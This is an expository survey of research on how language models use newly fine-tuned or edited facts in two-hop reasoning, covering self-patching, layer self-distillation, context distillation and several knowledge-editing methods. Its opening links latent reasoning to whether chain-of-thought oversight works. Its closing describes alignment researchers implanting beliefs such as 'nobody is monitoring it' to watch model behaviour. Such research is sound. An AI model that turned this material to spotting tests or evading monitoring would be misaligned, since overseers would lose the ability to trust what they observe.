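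The design follows *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), in which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then tested whether the model could combine these facts with what it already knew, such as the language spoken in Tokyo. The correct answers rose in the model's ranking whether the new fact was the first step or the second. Early layers supported this when the new fact came first, and late layers when it came second.

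The paper by Balesni and colleagues first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The revised version limits this failure to cases where both facts are invented and come from separate documents, and states that language models "are undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". The difference mattered to the researchers because, if models could combine facts only in writing, people could supervise them by reading what they write. The experiment with invented couples seems to support that hope, but the one with real programming languages undermines it. The researchers conclude that an artificial set-up can hide an ability that models have, and that facts appearing together in training can make models seem to have an ability they lack. They recommend testing supervision directly, on models carrying out whole tasks.

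The revision also leaves a gap between invented and real second facts that the researchers say they can't explain. Differences in learning rate, length of training and the use of paraphrases did not account for it. But in the successful experiment, the bridge entity is real as well as the second fact. Scala appeared in the original training text as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, while Hay appeared in a few dozen similar sentences.

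### The same entity as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how the network represents the bridge. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" makes the state that follows "Russ's spouse is" likely to produce "Hay" as the next token. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches the model what to do when "Hay" arrives as an input token. The two-hop question needs the result of the first lookup to serve as the input to the second, but neither kind of sentence trains the model to make the two representations alike.

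This hypothesis would explain why two of the conditions work. If both facts are in one document, the model can learn to link Russ to Showing without using Hay, and if it writes out its reasoning, "Hay" becomes an ordinary input token. The hypothesis also resembles Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse, in which a model represents an entity differently as a subject and as an object. It fits the successful experiment too if original training had already brought the two forms of "Scala" closer together, but Balesni and colleagues report no measurement of this and call their explanation speculation.

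Some support comes from models trained from scratch. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that a network can fit the two kinds of single fact with unrelated features, leaving nothing to connect the facts when a question requires both. The proposed remedy adds a training task in which the model receives each bridge entity and must return it unchanged. This forces the entity's input and output forms to agree, and models trained with the task learned to combine facts they had seen only separately. Because the data were artificial, the result shows that a mismatch can cause the failure and that removing the mismatch can fix it, but not that a mismatch caused the failures in Llama 3 or GPT-4o.

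### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the August 2026 study that found failures only when the second fact was new to two-hop questions, gives a more detailed account. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They built 273,600 two-hop training questions from 95% of the facts and reserved the other 5%. The model therefore saw every fact on its own but never had to use a reserved fact in a two-hop question during training. The same was true of the facts in Balesni and colleagues' 243 test triplets.

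To test whether the model formed a usable bridge, they replaced the hidden state at layer 5 where the bridge appears with a state from a different fact that ends in the same entity. In the running example, the replacement would be the state for Hay from a sentence that names Hay as somebody's boss. If the model still gives the right city, the layers above treat the two states as the same person.

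Early in training, the swap usually broke the answer. It worked more often as training went on, first with states from facts used in two-hop training questions and later with states from the reserved facts. Accuracy on unseen questions improved at about the same times. The lower layers thus learned to represent the bridge consistently, even for facts that were trained only on their own.

The problem was in the upper layers. For a direct question about a fact, the model had found the answer by layer 5, and a linear map could reproduce the rest of the computation. Blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For a two-hop question, blocking attention to the bridge in those layers reduced accuracy almost to zero. The upper layers have to perform the second lookup, but a fact that appears only on its own doesn't train them to do this, because the lower layers always look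 it up.

In their hypothesis, Balesni and colleagues emphasize the form of the bridge, whereas the 2026 study found consistent bridge representations but no lookup in the layers that need it. The forced-order experiment is some evidence that the missing lookup does not fully explain the two-hop curse. When Llama 3 learned Hay's birthplace, its lower layers could not change, so the upper ones must have learned at least part of the lookup. The model still failed, which suggests that the form of the input matters as well. However, the 2026 model trained for 3.5 million steps, and its bridge representations became consistent only late in training. Balesni and colleagues trained on their data once, so their models may never have reached that stage.

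Longer training alone helps, but only for some facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a similar small transformer, which fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts it had practiced combining, but after about 50 times as many steps it answered nearly 100%. For facts it had never practiced combining, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

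### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack a lookup that the lower layers have, one remedy is to train them to do it. The 2026 study fed hidden states for the reserved facts directly into layer 6 and trained the layers from there on to produce the answers. Although the model learned only from single facts, its scores improved substantially on questions that used a reserved fact as the second step. This result supports the view that the upper layers lacked the lookup, but the method requires knowing where the bridge forms and adds another stage of training.

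The other remedy changes the network so that the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, and each input passes through one set of layers twice. Anything the layers learn about Hay on the first pass is available on the second. The second pass also takes the first pass's output as its input, which pushes an entity's hidden state towards the form it has as an input. In the standard model, the bridge's state at layer 5 had almost no similarity to the same entity's state at layer 1 (a cosine of −0.003). In the looped model, the cosine was 0.81.

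The table compares the two models on the artificial data. "Practiced" means the fact comes from the group used in two-hop training questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | about 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Practiced | over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Reserved | about 0% | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | about 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80% in the second row and 60% in the last, and the difference between the two sets of results is unexplained. The gain is large in both sets. With a Llama design and natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the looped model scored 74% in the third row and 62% in the last. The researchers also trained these models from scratch, so their results do not show that looping would help an existing model.

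The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* reports that Wang and colleagues had already shared weights between layers to get their small transformer to combine unpracticed facts, though more slowly than practiced ones. He, Zhang and colleagues ask in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether the benefits of such prolonged training justify the computation it requires.

Someone who wants to add a few facts to a finished model can't redesign its layers, so they need to make each fact available where the second lookup happens, in a form that responds to the bridge state. IFMET's two-hop prompts and *CaKE*'s practice tasks, both described in the previous section, can be seen as attempts to do this for individual facts.

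### Writing out the intermediate step

Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to answer a direct question about Hay. Chain of thought worked for all four models that Balesni and colleagues tested, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. They suspect that new facts generalize less well in the larger model when it is fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The MQuAKE results showed a similar benefit for edited models when the chain was short.

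Training on the 450 triplets included worked examples of the reasoning. Without these examples, Llama 3 did significantly worse on new two-hop questions, even when it could write out the steps, but about as well on the single facts. A model that has only had new facts inserted may therefore know both facts and still not write the sentence that would connect them.

Models also rely on written steps for many real facts. Balesni and colleagues gave two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset to a range of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. Many of the models scored zero in most question categories when they had to answer immediately. With chain of thought, most answered some questions correctly in at least half of the categories. The gap may be narrower in larger models, but some of their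 immediate answers could be memorized. The researchers excluded models trained to reason before answering, because they can't always be stopped from doing so.

Such models write out intermediate steps by default, which probably hides the two-hop curse in much ordinary use. But they can use an inserted fact only if something in the question leads them to state it. A question about Russ's spouse does so by naming Russ and the relation. A question about who is married to somebody born in Showing starts from the birthplace instead of the person, so it runs into the reversal curse, which written reasoning only partly overcomes.

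## Drug and gene facts tracked through fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues mostly tested their models after training, so their results give little evidence about when a new fact becomes usable. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested models after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They use the term "knowing-using gap" for the difference between recalling new facts and answering questions that depend on them. They attribute this gap to fine-tuning leaving a new fact in layers where the rest of the computation doesn't use it.

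### New facts about real drugs and genes

The facts come from STaRK, a benchmark built on large knowledge bases. One part covers drugs, genes and diseases, and another covers academic papers, their authors and their fields. Before training, six Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered 3.8% to 6.0% of 1,000 sampled questions about single facts from each part, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

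Dai and colleagues trained the models on single-fact questions and then asked questions that combine facts:

- Chaining questions need two facts in sequence. For example, the model learns that IGFBP3 is a gene expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.
- Intersection questions ask for an entity that two facts share. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and also carries Propiolactone, along with a distracting fact about a side effect of Acitretin. The test question asks which protein carries both drugs.

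Both hops of a chaining question are therefore inserted facts, as they were with Balesni and colleagues' invented couples. But the names here are real, and the models had probably seen many of them in their original training.

One weakness of the data is that many genes are active in an embryo, so IGFBP3 is only one of many true answers to the training question. A model that recalls another of these genes has made no factual error, but it will probably get the chaining question wrong.

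Some experiments insert only the facts behind a single question, and others insert 1,000 facts together.

| | Small runs | Large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for chaining | 2, for one question | 1,000, for 500 questions |
| Length of training | 30 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Correct if | The output contains the answer, or the answer contains the output | The output matches an accepted answer exactly |
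| Used to study | When a fact becomes usable | Accuracy after training |

### The accuracy gap and the time lag

The accuracy gap compares direct recall with use at the end of training, $T_{\max}$:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}}(T_{\max}) - A_{\text{gen}}(T_{\max})$$

$A_{\text{mem}}$ is accuracy on the trained questions, and $A_{\text{gen}}$ is accuracy on the chaining or intersection questions. The time lag is $\Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}$, where $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the first epoch at which the model recalls all the inserted facts and $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the first of ten consecutive epochs at which it answers the combined question correctly.

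The table gives the averages for chaining in the small runs with biomedical facts. By the end of training, every model recalled all the facts it had learned.

| Model and training method | Facts recalled from epoch | Chaining question answered from epoch | Lag | Final chaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA | 10.9 | 16.9 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, full fine-tuning | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.61 |
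| LLaMA 3.2 3B, LoRA | 10.4 | 15.0 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, full fine-tuning | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 0.32 |

The lag is harder to interpret than the accuracy gap. The average for $T_{\text{gen}}$ covers only the runs that eventually answered the chaining question, a minority in most rows, while the average for $T_{\text{mem}}$ covers all runs that recalled their facts. Success also requires ten correct epochs, so a 30-epoch run counts as a failure if the model first answers the question correctly after epoch 21. Some runs that count as failures might have succeeded with longer training.

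Intersection questions were much easier, with final accuracy of 0.85 to 0.94. The answer to each is the object of both inserted facts, so the model can often get it right by repeating a word it has just learned to produce.

The same shortcut may raise the chaining scores in the small runs. A model trained on just two questions has only two new answers to choose from, and "Which drug targets" begins both the chaining question and one of the training questions, so the model could answer "Mecasermin" without identifying the gene. In runs with 500 questions, many share the same wording, and this shortcut should rarely work. Chaining accuracy in those runs was only 0.08 to 0.18 on the biomedical facts, although stricter marking may account for part of the drop. When Dai and colleagues varied the number of facts for the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the model correctly answered two of five chaining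 questions after training on 10 facts. With 100 to 10,000 facts, its accuracy stayed between 0.08 and 0.18.

The low scores in the large runs are also evidence about why Balesni and colleagues' models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. In the STaRK questions, only the names could be familiar, and the models usually failed, so a familiar bridge entity doesn't seem to be enough. However, many gene names are rare, and the models may have known little about them.

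### Moving a hidden state between layers

To find out whether the failed models held the facts they needed, Dai and colleagues developed a form of activation patching that they call self-patching. It moves a hidden state of the head entity, which is the subject of the first fact ("embryo" in the example). The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the chaining question and record the hidden states of the head entity's tokens after a source layer.
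2. Run the same question again, and replace the states of those tokens at a target layer with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual, and score the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.
5. Repeat the whole scan at later checkpoints of fine-tuning.

The scores form a square map with one row per source layer and one column per target layer. On the diagonal, the source and target layers are the same, so the patch changes nothing and the score is the ordinary model's. A good score off the diagonal means the model contains a state that would lead to the right answer if it were in a different layer.

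Self-patching resembles Biran and colleagues' back-patching, but it also moves states from earlier layers to later ones. Unlike causal tracing, it doesn't need a run in which the model answers correctly, so it can be used on questions the model gets wrong.

### How the map changes during training

Dai and colleagues found a similar sequence of maps in the small runs of Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. Before the model has memorized the facts, almost no patch helps. Around the epoch when it first recalls them, a region of successful patches appears away from the diagonal, although the unpatched model still gets the chaining question wrong. As training continues, the region expands toward the diagonal. It stops short in runs that stall and reaches the diagonal in runs that succeed, where the model then answers correctly without a patch.

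At the epoch of memorization, at least one patch fully restored the answer in 73% of the 26 LLaMA runs and 63% of the 43 Qwen runs that eventually succeeded. The unpatched models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs. This criterion is generous because only one patch has to work, and Qwen2.5 7B, with 28 layers, has 756 off-diagonal layer pairs. The percentages also exclude the runs that stalled.

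Progress might stop because the gradient of the training loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. If the model gives a correct one-token answer a probability $p$, the gradient for that token's score is $p - 1$, as in the table model of the reversal curse. It is −0.5 when the probability is 50%, but only −0.01 at 99%. The training data contain only single-fact questions, so once the model answers those confidently, there is almost no gradient left to change the weights, even if the fact hasn't reached the layers that a chaining question depends on.

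This explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues report no measurements of the gradients. It also does not explain why some runs get further than others before the loss fades. Zhang, Li and Wu gave a similar explanation for why direct statements teach models little more than which words occur together.

Their overall account, the knowledge-circuit misalignment hypothesis, holds that fine-tuning first stores a new fact wherever the training question is easiest to fit, often in early or very late layers. The model can recall the fact directly from there, but the fact doesn't reliably reach the middle layers, where multi-step questions depend on it. If this is right, a fine-tuned model should contain usable states in the wrong layers, and moving them should immediately improve its answers.

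### What the best patch recovers

Dai and colleagues tested this prediction on the large runs. Qwen2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts after training. Its scores on the chaining questions were as follows:

| Condition | Chaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.124 |
| Patch with a state from an unrelated question | 0.194 |
| Chain of thought | 0.390 |
| Best self-patch for each question | 0.504 |

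Patching improved chaining in all six models. Accuracy on the biomedical facts rose from 0.078–0.182 to 0.316–0.542. Accuracy on the academic facts was lower throughout, rising from 0.046–0.082 to 0.182–0.310.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.504, like the back-patching scores, is only an upper bound, because a question counts as recovered if any of the 784 pairs of layers, including the diagonal, gives the right answer. No pair worked for about half of the questions. Dai and colleagues suggest that a fact may be spread over several tokens, in which case moving the state of one entity would miss part of it.

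The control with unrelated states had fewer chances to succeed than the self-patch. It put a state from another question into the same layer it came from, so the search covered 28 layers instead of 784 layer pairs. More attempts would probably have raised the 0.194. The problem is more serious for intersection questions, where the unrelated patch raised accuracy from 0.774 to 0.890, nearly two thirds of the gain from the best self-patch, which reached 0.956.

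Other controls better support the idea that the patch moves information about the fact. In about 500 small runs that had memorized their facts but never answered the chaining question, patching the head entity's tokens recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random token. Patching the end of the prompt recovered 40%, which fits the usual account of recall.

The researchers also took the head entity's state from the single-fact training question and put it into the chaining question. Largely the same pairs of layers worked as with ordinary self-patching (a correlation of 0.80). In the embryo example, the training question doesn't mention drugs, so the state taken from it can't contain a hint about the second step from the chaining question's wording.

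The first version of the paper included a more practical test, which the later version leaves out. Dai and colleagues used two fixed pairs of layers for each model instead of searching for the best pair for each question. For Qwen2.5 7B, this gave a chaining accuracy of 0.409, achieving most of the gain from the full search. However, they did not explain how they combined the results of the two pairs, and they chose the pairs after seeing which ones worked best in the same experiments.

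Chain of thought scored 0.390, only about ten questions in 500 behind the fixed patches, and anyone can use it without changing hidden states. Its score may also be too low. Dai and colleagues marked a response wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:", and the models had just trained on 1,000 questions with immediate answers. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 did worse with chain of thought when its training included no worked examples. Dai and colleagues conclude that self-patching far exceeds chain of thought, but they compare the best of hundreds of self-patching attempts with a single chain-of-thought attempt.

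### Patches from early and late layers

Dai and colleagues plotted the 40 most effective pairs of layers and found two clusters. In one, patches moved states from late layers to earlier ones, as expected if facts simply surface too late. In the other, states from early layers helped when placed in middle layers, which late surfacing alone would not explain. Almost no patch into the last layers worked, probably because by then the last token already contains the information it gets from the entity.

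Late-to-middle patches have the same explanation as back-patching, since they give earlier layers a chance to use what a later state contains. An early-to-middle patch instead gives later layers an earlier state. If a state from layer 3 replaces the state at layer 14, the layers from 15 onward read the entity as it was at layer 3, without anything that layers 4 to 14 added. If this leads to the right answer, the model already had enough information about the entity at layer 3, and the original failure was not caused by that information arriving too late.

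Dai and colleagues conclude that the models store the fact in both early and late layers, in a form that doesn't fit the computation in between. The layers in between may instead add something that interferes, such as an older association with the same entity, and the patch may remove it. Their experiments don't distinguish these explanations. They also pooled all the questions when ranking the pairs, so the clusters don't show whether early and late states rescue the same questions.

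This result does not refute Biran and colleagues' account, which concerned facts from original training. Liu and colleagues, who also studied unedited models, interpret back-patching differently. They argue that the early layers may recall too little about the later steps of a chain, and that a deeper state makes up for this. Consistent with this, they found that the later entities in a chain were readable less often when the models answered incorrectly. Weak early recall would explain why late states help, but not why an early state helps when a patch moves it forward.

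### Training the middle layer to match a late one

Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method called layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). In distillation, one model or layer learns to imitate another. Here the middle layer's states for the head entity learn to imitate those of a later layer in the same model. The method adds a second term to the usual loss on the answer:

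$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\big\|h_i^{(\text{mid})} - \text{sg}\big(h_i^{(\text{late})}\big)\big\|^2}{\big\|h_i^{(\text{late})}\big\|^2}$$

- $T$ is the set of the head entity's tokens, and $h_i^{(\text{mid})}$ and $h_i^{(\text{late})}$ are the states of token $i$ at half and three quarters of the model's depth.
- $\text{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient. It treats the late state as a fixed target, so this term can lower the loss only by changing the layers up to the middle one.
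- Dividing by the size of the late state makes the term comparable across layers and models.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

The method trains only on single-fact questions, and the finished model needs no patching. The extra term keeps changing the weights after the model has memorized the answers, when the ordinary loss is almost zero. As expected, chaining accuracy kept rising in this phase, while it stayed flat with plain fine-tuning.

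The table gives chaining accuracy for the large biomedical runs, averaged over epochs 30 to 50 and over three training runs.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | LRSD, $\lambda = 0.1$ | LRSD, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.187 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.157 |

With the larger weight, accuracy nearly doubled on the Qwen models and rose by about 20% on the LLaMA models. LRSD did better than plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs, and direct recall stayed at 98% or more. But the gains were small in absolute terms, and the best model still failed more than four fifths of the chaining questions. Its gain was about a fifth of what the best self-patch had achieved on Qwen2.5 3B.

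Dai and colleagues chose the two layers in pilot runs on Qwen2.5 3B, using its chaining scores, and then applied the same relative depths to the other models. The pilots also varied the token position and the layers. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity did not improve accuracy (0.101, against 0.102 for plain fine-tuning), and aligning two late layers improved it only a little (0.117). Pulling layer 18 toward the earlier layer 11 raised accuracy to 0.159, which fits the finding that early states can help too. But pulling it toward layer 9 ruined the model's recall of the facts, so the useful range of early layers seems narrow.

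Misalignment between these two layers seems to be only part of the problem. On the chaining questions, which were not in the training data, LRSD with $\lambda = 1$ reduced the relative distance between the middle and late states from 0.34–0.71 before training to about 0.001, yet the models still failed most of the questions.

Training on this loss can make the distance that small without putting the fact in a more usable form. Because the late state is computed from the middle one, the distance also shrinks if the layers between them stop adding much to the entity's state. Even if the middle state does come to contain everything in the late one, the fact will be in the form the late layers give it, which may suit producing the next word better than looking up another fact. In a later comparison by Shi, LRSD scored below plain fine-tuning on questions that pass through an inserted bridge entity.

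## Training on the consequences as well as the fact

Dai and colleagues changed the training loss to move a fact into the layers where it is needed, with limited success. Another approach adds the fact's consequences to the training text, so the model doesn't have to infer them. For example, a model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can also be trained on sentences saying that the tower is in Italy and that its city's river is the Tiber. Lampinen and colleagues did this for reversals and syllogisms by adding a model's own inferences to the training data.

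Nobody can write down every consequence of a fact, so researchers have language models generate the training text. Their methods differ in what the generating model sees and in what the trained model has to imitate. All of them make evaluation harder, because when the generated text contains the answer to a test question, a correct answer may come from recall rather than inference.

### Copying a model that has the fact in its prompt

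Models use a fact much better when it is in their prompt, as the RippleEdits results showed. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, tried to transfer that behavior into the weights with context distillation. The teacher is a copy of the model with a one-sentence definition of a new entity in its prompt. The student is the same model without the definition, trained to match the teacher's predictions.

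1. A generator model reads the definition and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens each.
2. The teacher reads the definition and a continuation, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position.
3. The student reads the continuation alone, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's.

For a continuation $c$ in which the entity's name ends at position $\ell$, and a definition $d$, the loss is

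$$L = \frac{1}{|c| - \ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j})\ \|\ p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows the more they differ. The sum starts after the entity's name because the student has nothing to connect with the definition before that point.

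Suppose the new entity is ChatGPT and a continuation says that it can respond to questions. The teacher, which is given the definition of ChatGPT as a chatbot, assigns "respond" a higher probability than the student does, so training on this token changes the weights. Where the definition makes no difference to the next token, the two models' probabilities are nearly the same and the weights barely change. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the probability of every token in the continuation, including those that don't depend on the definition.

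Padmanabhan and colleagues used two tests. The easier one, Entity Inferences, covers simple conclusions. For example, a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror series should prefer "scared" to "athletic" as the completion of "Dracula makes me". The harder test measures perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about entities that first appeared in 2022. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the true continuation a higher probability. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

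| Method | Easy inferences, accuracy | Wikipedia sentences, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 28.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5% | 28.9 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-Neo itself | 61.8% | 26.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9% | 25.3 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 21.9 |

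On the easy test, three of the trained models did better than a model with the definition in its prompt. The two best had trained on text by GPT-3.5, which probably stated things that the definition only implies, so they may have done better partly because they had read the answers. On the Wikipedia sentences, training directly on the same continuations helped no more than training on the definition. Distillation achieved 63% of the gain from putting the definition in the prompt, and 57% for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights.

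A further experiment tested the definition and the continuations separately. Perplexity worsened from 31.0 to 33.6 when the continuations were right but the teacher's prompt defined another entity. With the right definition and continuations about ten other entities, it fell to 28.9, and adding the new entity's name to the start of those continuations lowered it to 26.7. Most of the information therefore came from how the definition changed the teacher's predictions, which is good evidence that the student learned more than the content of the generated sentences.

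The method works less well on false facts. On 150 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, it inserted 79.3% of the new objects, compared with 100% for ROME. The score for neighboring subjects fell from 53.7 to 22.8. The tests also measure loose associations more than chains of facts. A model can learn that a horror series is frightening without being able to use the series as a bridge entity.

### Practice questions with temporary facts

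*CaKE* takes its training questions from an analysis of how models answer two-hop questions. Suppose an edit makes a person a citizen of Japan instead of Switzerland. The training set contains several wordings of this statement and two kinds of practice question:

- **Clothes.** Three people wear red, blue and green, and the edited person is in green. The question asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Because the question refers to the person by a color, the network can identify them only after some processing, which should train later layers to hold the fact.
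- **Book pages.** A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. The question asks on which page the person's country of citizenship appears. The answer is a number, so the network has to use Japan as an intermediate step.

Colors and page numbers have no lasting connection with the people or countries, so the questions teach the model no outside facts that a test might ask about. The idea comes from Zhang, Li and Wu's indirect references, which assigned a color to Copperton. *CaKE* used a language model, GLM-4-plus, to write three questions per template, and generating the text for the whole dataset cost about 20 dollars. It then used LoRA to fine-tune the model being edited on all of this text.

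The table compares this with LoRA on the bare facts, using MQuAKE's counterfactual cases. The first score column gives accuracy on the individual steps of the chain.

| Model | Training text | Single steps | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Facts only | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| | With practice questions | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Facts only | 35.1% | 24.9% |
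| | With practice questions | 90.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Facts only | 93.1% | 53.2% |
| | With practice questions | 93.5% | 65.4% |

The gain of 30 or more points in the smaller models overstates how much the practice questions help propagation, because the models trained on bare facts had not learned those facts properly. Qwen2.5 got only 35.1% of the single steps right. The 70-billion-weight Llama model is a fairer comparison because it learned the facts equally well from both kinds of text. In that model, the practice questions added 12 points.

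Both kinds of practice question also have a weakness. The answer to the clothes question is "Japan", so it gives the model more training in producing the inserted object. The book question requires Japan as an intermediate step, but the prompt names Japan beside the page number, so the model can match one mention with another. It never has to use a hidden representation of Japan to look up something it already knows about the country, such as its capital.

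Scores on general tests of mathematics and common sense barely changed after the edits, staying within one point for the smaller Llama model. But in Shi's tests with CaKE's training data, the models kept only 25% to 39% of their correct answers on the same kind of fact about other subjects.

### Training the update rule

*PropMEND*, by Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), leaves the inserted text unchanged and trains the rule that turns it into a change to the weights. It extends MEND, an editor in which a second network converts the training gradient for a fact into an edit. PropMEND trains this network on facts paired with multi-hop questions about their consequences. The network modifies the gradient from the sentence stating the fact, and it is trained so that the updated model answers the questions. The questions are needed only for this training, so a new fact can later be inserted using just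 the sentence that states it.

Liu, Durrett and Choi report that their method is nearly twice as accurate as other methods on RippleEdits questions whose answers the inserted fact does not state. The advantage shrinks considerably for relations and entities absent from the second network's training, so part of what the network learns seems to be how to propagate particular relations. To test this, they built a dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, that links each invented subject to three real things. Its questions ask for facts that a model should already know about those things. The dataset is hard for other methods too. Shi's method, the subject of the next section, raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 8% to 34% on the familiar part and from 4% to 21% on the unfamiliar part.

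### Questions written from background stories

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with practice at reasoning in a three-stage method. Its premise is that a bare statement of a new fact does nothing to make a model connect that fact with anything else.

First, Gemini 3 writes a short news story for each fact. In the story for an edit that moves the invention of baseball to Japan, archaeologists have found rulebooks from 1630, and Dutch traders brought the game to America. Next, the model that will receive the edit writes 30 to 60 questions that require both the new fact and something the model already knows. If the edit makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, one question asks for the capital of the country where the speaker of "I Have a Dream" is a citizen. A filter removes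 questions that don't require the new fact. Finally, a teacher answers the questions with the story in its prompt, and the student, which sees the story only 10% of the time, learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They used MQuAKE's counterfactual cases and FictBio, a new set of 38 realistic changes such as a new prime minister or chief executive. FictBio replaces the real people with invented ones, so the models can't have learned about them beforehand. The table gives Qwen3's accuracy on multi-hop questions. The rows labeled "single-fact questions" use the same stories and the same distillation as the full method, but the training questions cover only the new fact.

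| Training | FictBio, answer only | FictBio, chain of thought | MQuAKE, answer only | MQuAKE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on single-fact questions | 86.5 | 83.5 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Single-fact questions, teacher gives answers | 88.7 | 92.0 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Single-fact questions, teacher gives reasoning | – | 44.4 | – | 60.8 |
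| Multi-step questions, teacher gives answers | 93.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions, teacher gives reasoning | – | 89.8 | – | 83.0 |

On MQuAKE, training on multi-step questions instead of single-fact ones raised accuracy without chain of thought from 36.0% to 89.0%. On FictBio, the same change added only five points because ordinary fine-tuning already did well there. It probably did well because every step in a FictBio question, apart from the new fact, relies on real-world knowledge that hasn't changed. No such knowledge exists about an invented prime minister, so questions about new officeholders have to end with the inserted name.

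When a model trained on answers alone reasoned in writing, its accuracy on MQuAKE fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. For example, one edit stated that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled the marriage, but then described it as fictional in its reasoning and went back to its earlier knowledge. Training on the teacher's full reasoning mostly prevented this. On FictBio, where the changes are plausible, training on full reasoning did slightly worse than training on answers alone, because the model sometimes copied irrelevant steps from the teacher's reasoning.

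When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements, both recall and multi-hop accuracy fell substantially. Without the stories, some teachers wrote that they had to go along with the user's fact even though it conflicted with reality, and students trained on this reasoning treated the fact as a temporary assumption. This fits Hase and colleagues' objection that an edit comes without the context people use to interpret a surprising claim.

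Gao and colleagues also wrote 32 FictBio questions by hand that each need two or three new facts. After multi-step training, Qwen3 answered 71.9% of them correctly when answering directly and 99.0% with chain of thought, compared with 62.5% and 84.4% after training on single-fact questions. Balesni and colleagues' models scored at chance when they had to combine two invented facts without writing out any reasoning. The settings differ too much for a close comparison, since Qwen3 is a larger model and was trained on news stories about well-known countries and companies. Gao and colleagues also note that the trained models sometimes applied the new facts where they did not belong.

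### Documents that take the fact for granted

In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes a large number of varied documents, such as news reports, textbook pages and forum posts, all consistent with the false fact. The target model then trains on these documents as ordinary text, rather than on questions. If the fact were that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, one document might be a hotel review that praises the view of the tower from Trastevere. Most of the documents would mention the fact in passing, as real text does with real facts.

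AI alignment researchers have particular reasons to want beliefs of this kind. They can implant in a model the belief that nobody is monitoring it, then observe what it does. They could also replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. Neither works if the model can only recite the implanted fact. If a model states that it is unmonitored when asked, but does not rely on this when it acts, researchers learn little about how it would behave if it believed it was unmonitored.

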